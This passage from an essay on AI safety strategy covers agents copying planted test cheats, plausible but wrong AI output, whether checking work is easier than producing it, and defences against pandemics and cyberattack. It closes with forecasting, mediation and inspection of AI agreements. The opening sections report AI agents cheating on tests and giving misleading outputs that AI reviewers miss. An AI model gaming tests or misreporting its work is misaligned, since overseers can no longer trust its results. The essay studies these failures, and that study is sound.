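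The study covers one kind of programming task, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so it is too early to say which models generally resist copying cheats.

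A reviewer could easily spot these cheats, so they aren't the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. But the experiments show that agents who read each other's work don't provide independent evidence. A research programme could keep some teams apart, but it would lose some of the benefit of sharing, which seemed to help Anthropic's agents.

### Output that only looks right

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks plausible but shallow AI work, or "slop", is a more likely route to disaster than scheming. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (Abram Demski, 2025) quotes his account of how this could happen. A company builds an AI that greatly speeds up research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence. The answer looks fine at first but is wrong. The team can't test it on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, so the company believes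 the problem is solved and goes ahead.

Demski saw a small version of this when he asked the models of the time for mathematical proofs. They often assumed what they were supposed to prove, and as the models improved, he took longer to find the flaw. He concluded that they strongly preferred "convincingness over correctness". In mathematics this complaint is now largely out of date, because AI systems can write proofs that Lean checks. Demski had suggested asking for a machine-checkable version whenever he could no longer judge a proof.

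The complaint is still a serious one where no such checker exists. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI outputs on very hard tasks are quite often extremely misleading, though its author had not seen Anthropic's models tell direct and obviously intentional lies. Some outputs were wrong about a key point, apparently because another AI's output had misled the model. AI reviewers were also much more likely to miss cheating if they weren't told to look for it.

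One reader of Demski's essay asked why an AI that produces bad safety ideas would be better at improving itself. If its ideas for both only sound good, the reader argued, it shouldn't be able to build a dangerous successor. Demski answered that a company can quickly test whether an idea makes a model more capable today, and discard it if it doesn't, but can't quickly test what the idea will lead to after several more rounds of development. The same AI could therefore be useful for improving capabilities but unreliable about long-term safety.

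The reader also doubted that convincing wrong answers are the main problem, since companies might go ahead even if the AI admitted it had no solution. Demski conceded that his position partly depends on "I don't know" being a much better answer than convincing slop. The argument from Bowkis and colleagues also partly depends on this, because false confidence does extra damage only if the company would have stopped had the AI admitted its uncertainty.

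### Is checking easier than producing?

If Christiano is right that checking research is much easier than producing it, a modest number of competent people could supervise a very large AI workforce. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives some examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but checking a solution is easy. Engineers need years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. They can't see whether it is secure, though, which would often matter more in safety work.

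Wentworth believes this disagreement explains most of the difference between his views on AI and Christiano's. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he gives a counterexample from computer science. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops running, but no general method can tell for every program whether it will stop. He argues that checking is easier than producing among problems that are easy to check, which is a much less impressive claim.

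In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he gives an everyday example. When he researches almost any piece of furniture or appliance in his house, he finds faults he would have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for them when he was shopping, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. He expects alignment work delegated to AI to have unnoticed faults for the same reason, though he gives it some chance of success. A commenter had the opposite experience with popular products, mostly discovering clever features they hadn't known about.

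In the comments on the computer science example, one reader pointed out that people who delegate work don't have to accept whatever they get. Someone who wants a program that stops can ask for one that obviously stops and send back anything less clear. The reader also said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth replied that reviewing is easier only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. The reader answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegation only needs a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

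AI can also help with the checking, as Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. A person may struggle to find a subtle bug in a large program, but if a second AI points to a possible bug, the person can much more easily tell whether it is real. Another commenter on Wentworth's post objected that confirming one bug doesn't show that there are no others.

Christiano and Leike are probably right that people can recognize most faults once somebody points them out. But a safety assessment has to establish that no serious fault remains, and the main difficulty seems to be that the only evidence for this is that the critics found nothing.

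The strength of the evidence from AI critics' clean reports depends on how often the critics miss faults and whether they miss the same ones. If a critic finds nine out of ten serious faults, a clean report cuts the odds of a serious fault by a factor of ten. A clean report from a second such critic would cut them tenfold again if its misses were independent of the first's. If the second critic is a copy of the first, its report may add almost nothing. Clean reports from a thousand copies may therefore be little better evidence than one, just as a hundred passed tests may be little better than one if the tests share a flaw.

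Carlsmith replies that much alignment research is normal science, which people judge fairly well. He adds that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the checking problem, because it also holds up work on AI capabilities and medicine. But he notes that mistakes in other fields may do less harm and that the solutions may come too late. He also accepts that a safety case for the first automated researcher is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of experimental evidence into an accurate estimate of risk.

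This is the task that worries Bowkis and colleagues, so the two positions are closer than they appear. If Carlsmith is right to be cautiously optimistic about building the first automated researcher, people can at least begin without relying on AI judgement they can't check. They could still miss a shared flaw, and the task gets harder as they pass more of the research to AI.

### Two possible repairs

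Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train AI systems to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably. One is to train them on related tasks that people can judge, and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and thereby become good at designing better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict a faulty measurement. And if people can't judge the new tests, they can't tell whether the skill carried over.

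The other approach is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Most versions break a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue until the dispute comes down to a single point that a person can decide. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a weaker model apply to a stronger one. Breaking up the question helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

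Combining the answers is harder. Existing methods mostly assume that the answers fit together in a simple way, like the steps of a logical argument. In a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities that depend on one another, and no existing method handles this well.

One research project Bowkis and colleagues propose would reduce the number of results to combine. An agent would periodically run a few new experiments, chosen to capture as much as possible of what a large body of research had found. Researchers would score these experiments by how well another agent could predict the original findings from them alone. People would have far less to check, though a flaw shared by all the original research could persist in the new experiments.

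### Where the objection applies

The objection is strongest for contributions used mainly to support a judgement that an AI system is safe, such as passed safety tests, reports that critics found no problem, and arguments that a training method will keep working on a more capable model. The amount of such work matters much less than the number of independent methods used to produce it.

This problem partly affects better training methods. If agents find a way to make a model lie less often, the model's users benefit even if nobody can prove that it will be honest in every situation. The danger comes when a developer treats many such improvements as proof that a much stronger system is safe to deploy.

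The objection hardly applies to work that has its own reliable check. A vaccine that succeeds in a well-run trial works whether or not people understand the AI that helped design it. If Lean confirms that a program has a certain property, it doesn't matter that the agents that wrote the proof all think alike, though people still have to check that the property is the one they need.

Evidence of danger is also much more reliable than evidence of safety. In the example with ten tests, a safe system never fails, so a single genuine failure shows that the system is unsafe, even if the other tests share a flaw. A thousand agents with the same blind spots can still find a real problem, and a person can then usually confirm it.

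## Defence against pandemics and cyberattack

Cleaner indoor air and repaired software protect people even if nobody knows how to align a powerful AI. Carlsmith's strategy includes hardening the world in this way, and most of the work is the kind skilled people already do. But partial success helps much more against a pandemic than against a hacker. Several mediocre measures can together stop an outbreak, while a single missed flaw may let an attacker into a computer system.

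### How mediocre measures stop an outbreak

Suppose each infected person infects three others on average. A measure that cuts spread by 30% lowers this figure to 2.1, so cases still more than double with every round of infection. A second such measure brings it to 1.47 and a third to 1.03, which still leaves the outbreak growing slightly. A fourth brings it to 0.72, and the outbreak shrinks.

If there are 1,000 cases when the measures start, the tenth round of infection brings about 59 million new cases with no measures (ignoring immunity), 1,330 with three measures and 38 with four. The fourth measure is no more effective than the others, so dropping any one of the four would raise the number of new cases in that round from 38 to 1,330.

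Small improvements can also matter a great deal. Three measures that each cut spread by 32% instead of 30% bring the figure to 0.94, which makes a fourth measure unnecessary. Mild optimization can plausibly produce improvements of that size.

A more contagious disease needs more measures. If each case infects 15 others, roughly as with measles, it takes eight measures that each prevent 30% of infections. The measures must also prevent different infections. If the same careful households adopt all four, and the first measure already prevents every infection that the others could, each case still infects 2.1 others.

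### What AI can speed up

Early detection gives the other measures more time. If a round of infection takes five days and each case infects three others, an outbreak noticed 15 days sooner has a 27th as many new cases. AI can search hospital reports and genetic sequences from wastewater for anything unusual. Searching the wastewater sequences is hard for people because most of the genetic material in sewage comes from harmless or unknown microbes. But somebody still has to collect the samples and run the sequencing machines, and a government has to act on an alarm that may be false.

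Ventilation, filters and germicidal light make indoor air cleaner. Far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres, inactivates airborne viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates human skin. Once installed, far-UVC lamps work against a new virus before anyone has noticed it. They disinfect air quickly in laboratory tests, but there is much less evidence on how many infections they prevent in occupied buildings, and they produce some ozone. AI could model the airflow in a building, work out where to put the lamps and help engineers design cheaper ones. Factories still have to make the lamps, and regulators need studies of long-term exposure.

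Protective equipment depends even more on manufacturing. A well-fitting N95 respirator already filters out about 95% of the particles that are hardest to catch. AI might help design a more comfortable reusable version, or predict where supplies will run short, but in 2020 the main problem was that hospitals didn't have enough respirators.

Faster vaccine design would save little time by itself. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved at most two days. Most of the remaining time went on trials and production. AI could save more time by helping researchers develop vaccines against families of viruses in advance, so that early trials are finished before an outbreak begins.

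Finding an antibody or another protein that attaches to a virus can take longer, so better design might help more there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and code. Biologists usually use specialized models for this. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the laboratory figures. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets, and specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized model, reported 19%.

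The gap is smaller in practice than it looks. If each design has a 10.9% chance of binding, a laboratory has to test 26 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 19%, it has to test 15.

In a second experiment, the model rewrote parts of existing antibodies, which is probably easier. Of 182 new sequences for nanobodies, a small type of antibody, 70% bound to their targets. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 66% still bound to theirs. OpenAI's newest internal model beat RFdiffusion on a computer benchmark, where 43.7% of its designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's, but no laboratory has tested those designs yet.

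To become a medicine, a protein that binds to a virus must also block infection, stay stable in the body and cause no serious side effects. Showing that it does all this requires animal studies and human trials.

Screening DNA orders is meant to prevent deliberate attacks. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is legitimate and whether the requested sequence is dangerous. Older software mainly compares sequences with known threats, while AI can help predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. But if only nine in ten suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can go to the tenth. Partial coverage therefore helps less here than it does with air cleaning, since a virus doesn't seek out unprotected buildings. Closing the gap requires agreements between countries and laws that cover every supplier.

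### Why one flaw may be enough

Software attackers also look for whatever the defenders have missed. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and its developers have a 99% chance of fixing each one. The chance that they fix them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and on average ten flaws remain. For even odds of fixing them all, they would need about a 99.93% chance of fixing each one. By contrast, measures that prevented 99% of infections would end any known outbreak.

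A single flaw can also affect many systems at once. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* gives the example of a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, that put millions of systems at risk overnight when it was discovered in 2021.

The calculation understates the defender's chances, because an attacker still has to find one of the remaining flaws. If the attacker has a 10% chance of finding each remaining flaw, the chance of finding at least one is about 63%. If the attacker has to get through three separate layers of defence, each with that 63% chance, the chance of getting through all three is 25%. Layers therefore restore some of the multiplication that helps against disease, as long as the same trick doesn't work on all of them.

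### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

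Not all of this was due to the new model. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* points out that Firefox's security fixes rose from 25 in January to about 65 a month in February and March, when Mozilla was using an older Claude model with better software around it, and then to 423 in April.

Progress was much slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check.

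By November the gap had grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings, of which Anthropic's public list marked only 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes had been added since September. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone, according to KIberblick, a German site that checked its figures. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own dashboard shows 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix. Anthropic had passed only 5,087 findings on to maintainers, so they had fixed about 12% of what they received. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft repair in their own products.

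People are the bottleneck in checking possible security flaws. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that, as of October, Anthropic had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the reports he received, and 19 didn't describe a vulnerability.

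Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that unpaid volunteers make most of the security fixes for JavaScript software. The team that publishes many of the official notices about security flaws in this software stopped work for nearly three weeks in September and October to rest. It still published a record 34 notices in September.

AI can also do part of the repair work. Companies used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, where they didn't have to wait for an outside volunteer. A modest AI that wrote and tested good repairs could therefore do more for open-source software than one that found another 10,000 flaws.

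### Removing a whole class of flaw

Developers can also make certain flaws impossible instead of finding them one by one. In formal verification, they state precisely what a program must never do, such as write outside its assigned memory, and prove that no input can make it do so. A proof checker such as Lean confirms each step. Some modern programming languages rule out many memory errors in a similar way.

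Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each reported that about 70% of their serious security flaws were memory errors. If proofs removed 700 of the 1,000 flaws in the earlier example, and developers fixed each of the other 300 with a probability of 0.99, the chance that none remained would be about 0.05, more than a thousand times the 0.00004 chance without the proofs.

Until recently, formal verification took too much skilled labour for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core with about 9,000 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years. OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem amounted to about 440 years of work. At the seL4 rate, that much labour would verify about 200,000 lines, less than 1% of the Linux kernel. Verifying most of the world's important software would take a great deal of AI labour, but a company could afford to start with the parts attackers most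 want to break.

People still have to check that the proof covers the right property. This often takes an expert, as Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out about proofs of new attacks on ciphers. A verified program can also run on faulty hardware, and an employee can still give a password to the wrong person.

### Replacing weakened cryptography

A program can implement a cipher correctly and still be insecure if the mathematics behind the cipher is weak. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

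On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI made a more serious announcement. They said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They also said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

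The remedy is to replace the old methods with the new standards everywhere. Three days earlier, the US government had urged organizations to speed up the switch, and Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) records the support of eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migrations to take several more years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

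This takes a huge amount of ordinary work. An organization has to list every program, certificate and device that uses the old methods, replace each one and check that everything can still communicate. AI can search code for the old methods and write the replacements, though some old devices may need new hardware. The migration cannot protect messages that somebody has already recorded and may be able to decrypt later.

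The discovery may have been closer to strong optimization, since human cryptographers had studied these methods without publishing the weaknesses. Ordinary labour can deal with the result only because people had already invented and tested a replacement. NIST began its search for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. If these weaknesses had come to light in 2015, programmers would have had no finished standard to move to, and hiring more of them could not have made up for that.

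The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already changing its cryptographic standards. New attacks can expose a weak candidate before billions of devices depend on it. Green added that this benefit assumes AI doesn't break all the new methods too.

### When attackers have the same abilities

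All of these tools can also help attackers. A model that finds flaws for a software company can find them for a criminal, and one with enough biological knowledge to help design a medicine may have enough to help somebody do harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws can help defenders, but also that it meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk and needs stronger safeguards.

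Progress may even have favoured attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months) on a combined index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation.

The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organizations published 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in model use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Defenders do gain something from skill at exploiting flaws, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms.

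Defenders can still gain the advantage over attackers if they get a head start. Glasswing relies on this, as does an open letter from August in which OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies called for urgent work on defences. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports their warning that organizations had only months to prepare. At the average pace since April, about 90 fixes a month, open-source maintainers would need around four years to deal with the Glasswing reports they already have. They may clear the backlog faster than that, since Anthropic probably misses some fixes and some reports need none, but a few months is still too short.

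Companies can also restrict who gets the most dangerous abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Defenders have other access that attackers usually lack, such as internal logs and the power to change the system. But restrictions on models probably won't last long. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that by mid-May, outside tests suggested an OpenAI model was as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws.

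Cost may favour defenders in the long run. One repair can protect everyone who installs it, and each repaired flaw leaves attackers with fewer to find. If a program has 1,000 flaws, and each scan finds half of those remaining and developers fix them all, about one is left after ten scans. Evidence from curl gives this some support. People and several AI tools had already checked its code heavily, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw when it first examined it. But a flaw that today's models can't detect would survive all ten scans, and a stronger model may find it later.

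Defence looks more expensive against pandemics than against cyberattacks, because a software repair can reach a billion computers within days, while vaccinating a billion people takes a billion doses. This makes it more important to limit access to dangerous biological knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, with OpenAI's safety filters switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four biology benchmarks relevant to misuse. OpenAI first released the model only to a limited group of trusted organizations.

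People defending against disease have one advantage over software developers, since clean air and good respirators work against almost any airborne disease, including one that somebody designed in secret. AI can make respirators and air-cleaning equipment cheaper and better, but governments and businesses have to buy and install them before an outbreak, when there is little public pressure to do so.

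## Institutions that forecast, negotiate and regulate better

Vaccines and software repairs limit the damage a dangerous AI can do, but they don't stop anybody from building one. Advocates of a pivotal act want a single AI-enabled feat to prevent that. Governments, courts and companies might also prevent it together by licensing large AI projects, inspecting them and agreeing on limits. People already know how to do these things but often do them slowly or badly, and modest AI might help.

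Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2025), in the Forethought essay *AI Tools for Existential Security*, describe tools that would help people see what is coming, for example through better forecasts, and others that would make it easier to negotiate agreements and verify that everyone keeps them. They argue for deliberately speeding up such tools because the order in which abilities arrive matters. For example, if a dangerous ability will arrive in ten months and a good way to monitor it in twelve, finishing the monitoring three months early would make it ready first, even if AI progress as a whole is no slower.

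### Acts and processes

Andrew Critch separates the change the world needs from the way people bring it about. His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is an "AI immune system", made up of a far more secure internet and a network of emitters that can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. The same outcome could come from a pivotal act, in which one laboratory builds the whole system alone, or from a pivotal process, in which several companies design the parts and many states install them on their own territory.

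Critch thinks the process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thinks it is easier, even though many parties have to coordinate, because planning a unilateral act does harm long before anyone carries it out. If a laboratory intends to destroy everyone else's chips, its rivals will fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and they will hurry to act first. The laboratory also has to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether they might one day do the same to the laboratory.

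Yudkowsky replied in the comments that a plan can easily sound less scary when it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs in order to be frank about how scary such plans are. Another reader suspected that each emitter would in practice be a small missile, so a false alarm could mean an attack on another country.

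This is a fair objection to Critch's example, which relies heavily on force. It is weaker against licences, audits and export controls, which states already use without a world government. But someone would still have to show that these milder measures are enough, a question Critch deliberately left aside.

John Wentworth raised a different objection in a discussion that also produced *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*. He said Critch had listed the problems with a unilateral act without comparing them to the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. He thought aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after accounting for others' reactions. Critch answered that this still ignored the harm done by the intentions leading up to the act.

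A third participant asked what the laboratory would do after melting the chips. Every government would treat it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories, so the laboratory would need an AI that could defeat the world's armies and probably help it govern afterwards. Such an AI might not be much easier to build safely than a fully aligned one. Wentworth agreed that melting the chips would not be pivotal unless something also stopped people from making new ones.

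In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that strict limits on powerful computers would be an unusual political success by historical standards. But he still thinks ordinary policy influence has a much better chance of achieving them than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. He also thinks that preferring to rely on one laboratory's overwhelming power requires extreme confidence about the details of politics, and that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to know enough about government to justify that confidence.

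No one in this exchange gives a detailed estimate for either route. A lot depends on how many institutions have to take part. Suppose ten states each have an independent 80% chance of adopting a good rule. The chance that all ten adopt it is only 11%, but the chance that at least seven do is 88%, so a process that needs only seven is much more likely to succeed. Limits on AI might work with only some countries or might need nearly all of them. If only a few countries can make advanced chips, an agreement among those few might be enough. If developers can easily move to a country without rules, one country that stays out can undo much of the work, just as DNA companies that don't screen orders can undermine screening by the others.

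### Tests that governments have already failed

In their second published conversation, from September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how governments would respond to AGI. Yudkowsky's default prediction was that they wouldn't. He thought it more than 50% likely that any given government would prepare for AGI no better than it had for pandemics before 2020 or for the mortgage crisis of 2007. If a government did respond, he expected it to do the wrong thing in some unpredictable way. In early 2020, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests while the official tests were giving bad results.

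He also mentioned gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Governments had not agreed on a global ban, even though a pandemic had just killed millions of people. In May 2025 a US executive order only restricted federal funding for the most dangerous experiments.

Ngo suggested that Yudkowsky was picking the pessimistic examples. Many countries had imposed lockdowns of unprecedented severity, which few people would have predicted, and Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't predicted them either. Yudkowsky also gave an example of cooperation that had worked, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders and avoided steps that might lead to a full nuclear exchange. He took this as the upper limit of what we can expect, and doubted that today's governments could repeat it.

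Christiano is not very optimistic about governments either. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and Covid lowered his confidence. He therefore argues for policy only on the grounds that the alternative is worse. Yudkowsky said that a world in which only two centralized actors could build AGI would be "VASTLY safer", though he put the chance of survival in that world below 50%. So even on his view, institutions could help a great deal by keeping the number of developers small, but he doesn't expect them to manage it.

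One proposal in the discussion of gain-of-function research was to campaign for a ban on it as practice for seeking a ban on dangerous AI. Campaigners would learn what works, or at least which obstacles to expect, and a failure would not turn the AI industry against them.

These cases also suggest that AI tools can help by supplying missing information or labour, but are much less useful when officials have the information and lack the incentive or authority to act on it. In early 2020, for example, hospitals already had working tests, and a better forecast would not have given them permission to use the tests.

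### Forecasts at almost no cost

Forecasting is the part of this programme with the best evidence. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly tests AI systems (bots) against experienced human forecasters (Pros). Metaculus reports that 173 bots took part in its spring 2026 tournament, which had 297 scored questions about events that would be settled between January and May. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for a team of the best ten bots since 2024. A score of zero means the bots did as well as the Pros.

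| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | Statistically significant lead for Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | -11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | -8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | -17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | -20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of -20 therefore means the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. At -0.26, the difference is about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Individually, the best people still do better than the best bots. In the summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

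A team of all 274 bots scored -12.08, so choosing the best forecasters helped much more than adding extra ones.

A second benchmark shows similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. One of these systems was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

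Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute behind ForecastBench also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment preferred Metaculus, which keeps its human forecasts up to date. The Pros had been beating AI systems easily there, but they lost most of that lead in the two most recent seasons.

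Good Judgment's other objection, that an AI may do well by copying market prices, is more serious for institutions. When GPT-4.5 could see the market price, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with it. In a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, an AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied on market-based trackers. There is usually no market price to copy for the questions a regulator wants answered, such as how likely a particular laboratory's next model is to cause a serious accident.

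Some experienced forecasters have nevertheless changed their minds. De Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they were close. AI systems then held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition open to people and bots. De Neufville works with a company that makes one such system.

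The main gain may be cheaper and faster forecasts. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters needs weeks and thousands of dollars to answer one question. A regulator with AI forecasters could ask hundreds of questions a day and see which answers had changed.

Alexander's first open problem is whether AI can make conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. Policy depends on these forecasts, which can mislead even when they are accurate. Suppose AI development is equally likely to be in a calm or a dangerous period. The yearly chance of an accident is 10% in a calm period and 40% in a dangerous one, and a licensing rule would halve either figure. Governments adopt the rule 10% of the time in calm periods and 90% of the time in dangerous ones. A perfect forecaster would put the chance of an accident at 18.5%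 if governments adopt the rule and 13% if they don't. The chance is higher with the rule because governments mostly adopt it in dangerous periods, even though it halves the risk. Officials need to know how the rule itself would change the risk, and no tournament that scores ordinary forecasts tests for that.

Forecasting skill is also hard to measure for rare disasters. Suppose the true yearly risk of some catastrophe is 3%, and one forecaster says 3% while another says 1%. It would take about 230 independent questions of this kind for the results to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1 on average. The Metaculus questions provide hundreds of answers within months, but nobody will get 230 independent results about AI catastrophes. Institutions will have to assume that skill on ordinary questions carries over to catastrophic risks, which makes risk assessment one of the hard-to-supervise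 tasks.

### Help with reaching agreement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI as a mediator, which tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. People in the UK, in small groups, each wrote down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafted statements that the group might agree on, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated vote, then showed the group the winning statements. Members criticized the group's favourite, and the system wrote a new version.

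The more than 5,000 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. On an evenly divided question, that is like four people in a hundred changing sides. The experiment suggests that AI can do a competent person's job of finding common ground, for as many groups as want it. It doesn't show that AI can beat a good diplomat, because the human mediators were other participants, not professionals.

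AI had a more limited role in a larger public exercise in 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed about 4,000 ideas for its future and voted on them more than a million times. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, summarized the results. Local officials could not have read nearly that many opinions by themselves, but they still had to decide how to respond.

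Neither case resembles a negotiation between rival AI companies. The British participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. Two companies might both sincerely prefer a slower race and have a text they both like, yet neither will slow down unless it can verify whether the other has.

### How good verification has to be

Suppose a company that secretly breaks an agreement gains 4 units if it isn't caught and loses 6 if it is. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 40%, so even mediocre inspections are enough to deter it. But if cheating could bring a decisive lead worth 1,000 units, inspections would have to catch it more than 99.4% of the time.

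Agreements about ordinary safety standards are probably close to the first case. An agreement to limit the pace of AI development, as OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026, could be closer to the second, because a company that cheats might gain a permanent lead.

AI can make inspections much more frequent. If a single inspection has a 10% chance of catching a violation, weekly inspections for a year have a 99.6% chance of catching it at least once, just above the required level. An AI inspector could also read a company's confidential training records, report only whether the company had kept to the agreement, and then delete its copy. Companies and states would be more willing to let in such an inspector than a human one, who can't promise to forget what they have read.

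But the calculation assumes that the inspections are independent. As with the safety tests that shared a flaw, a trick that fools one AI inspector works every week, so the chance of detection may stay near 10% all year unless different parties build different inspectors. Both sides would also have to trust the AI inspector, and a state that doesn't want inspectors in its data centres can keep them out. Inspectors would also need to catch violations early, since discovering in December that a company gained a decisive lead in June is not much use.

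False alarms add up too. If twenty companies are each inspected weekly and 1% of inspections raise a false alarm, the inspectors will make about ten false accusations a year. People could investigate ten cases, but Critch's emitters would destroy ten innocent companies' computers if nobody checked first.

### Tools that few people use

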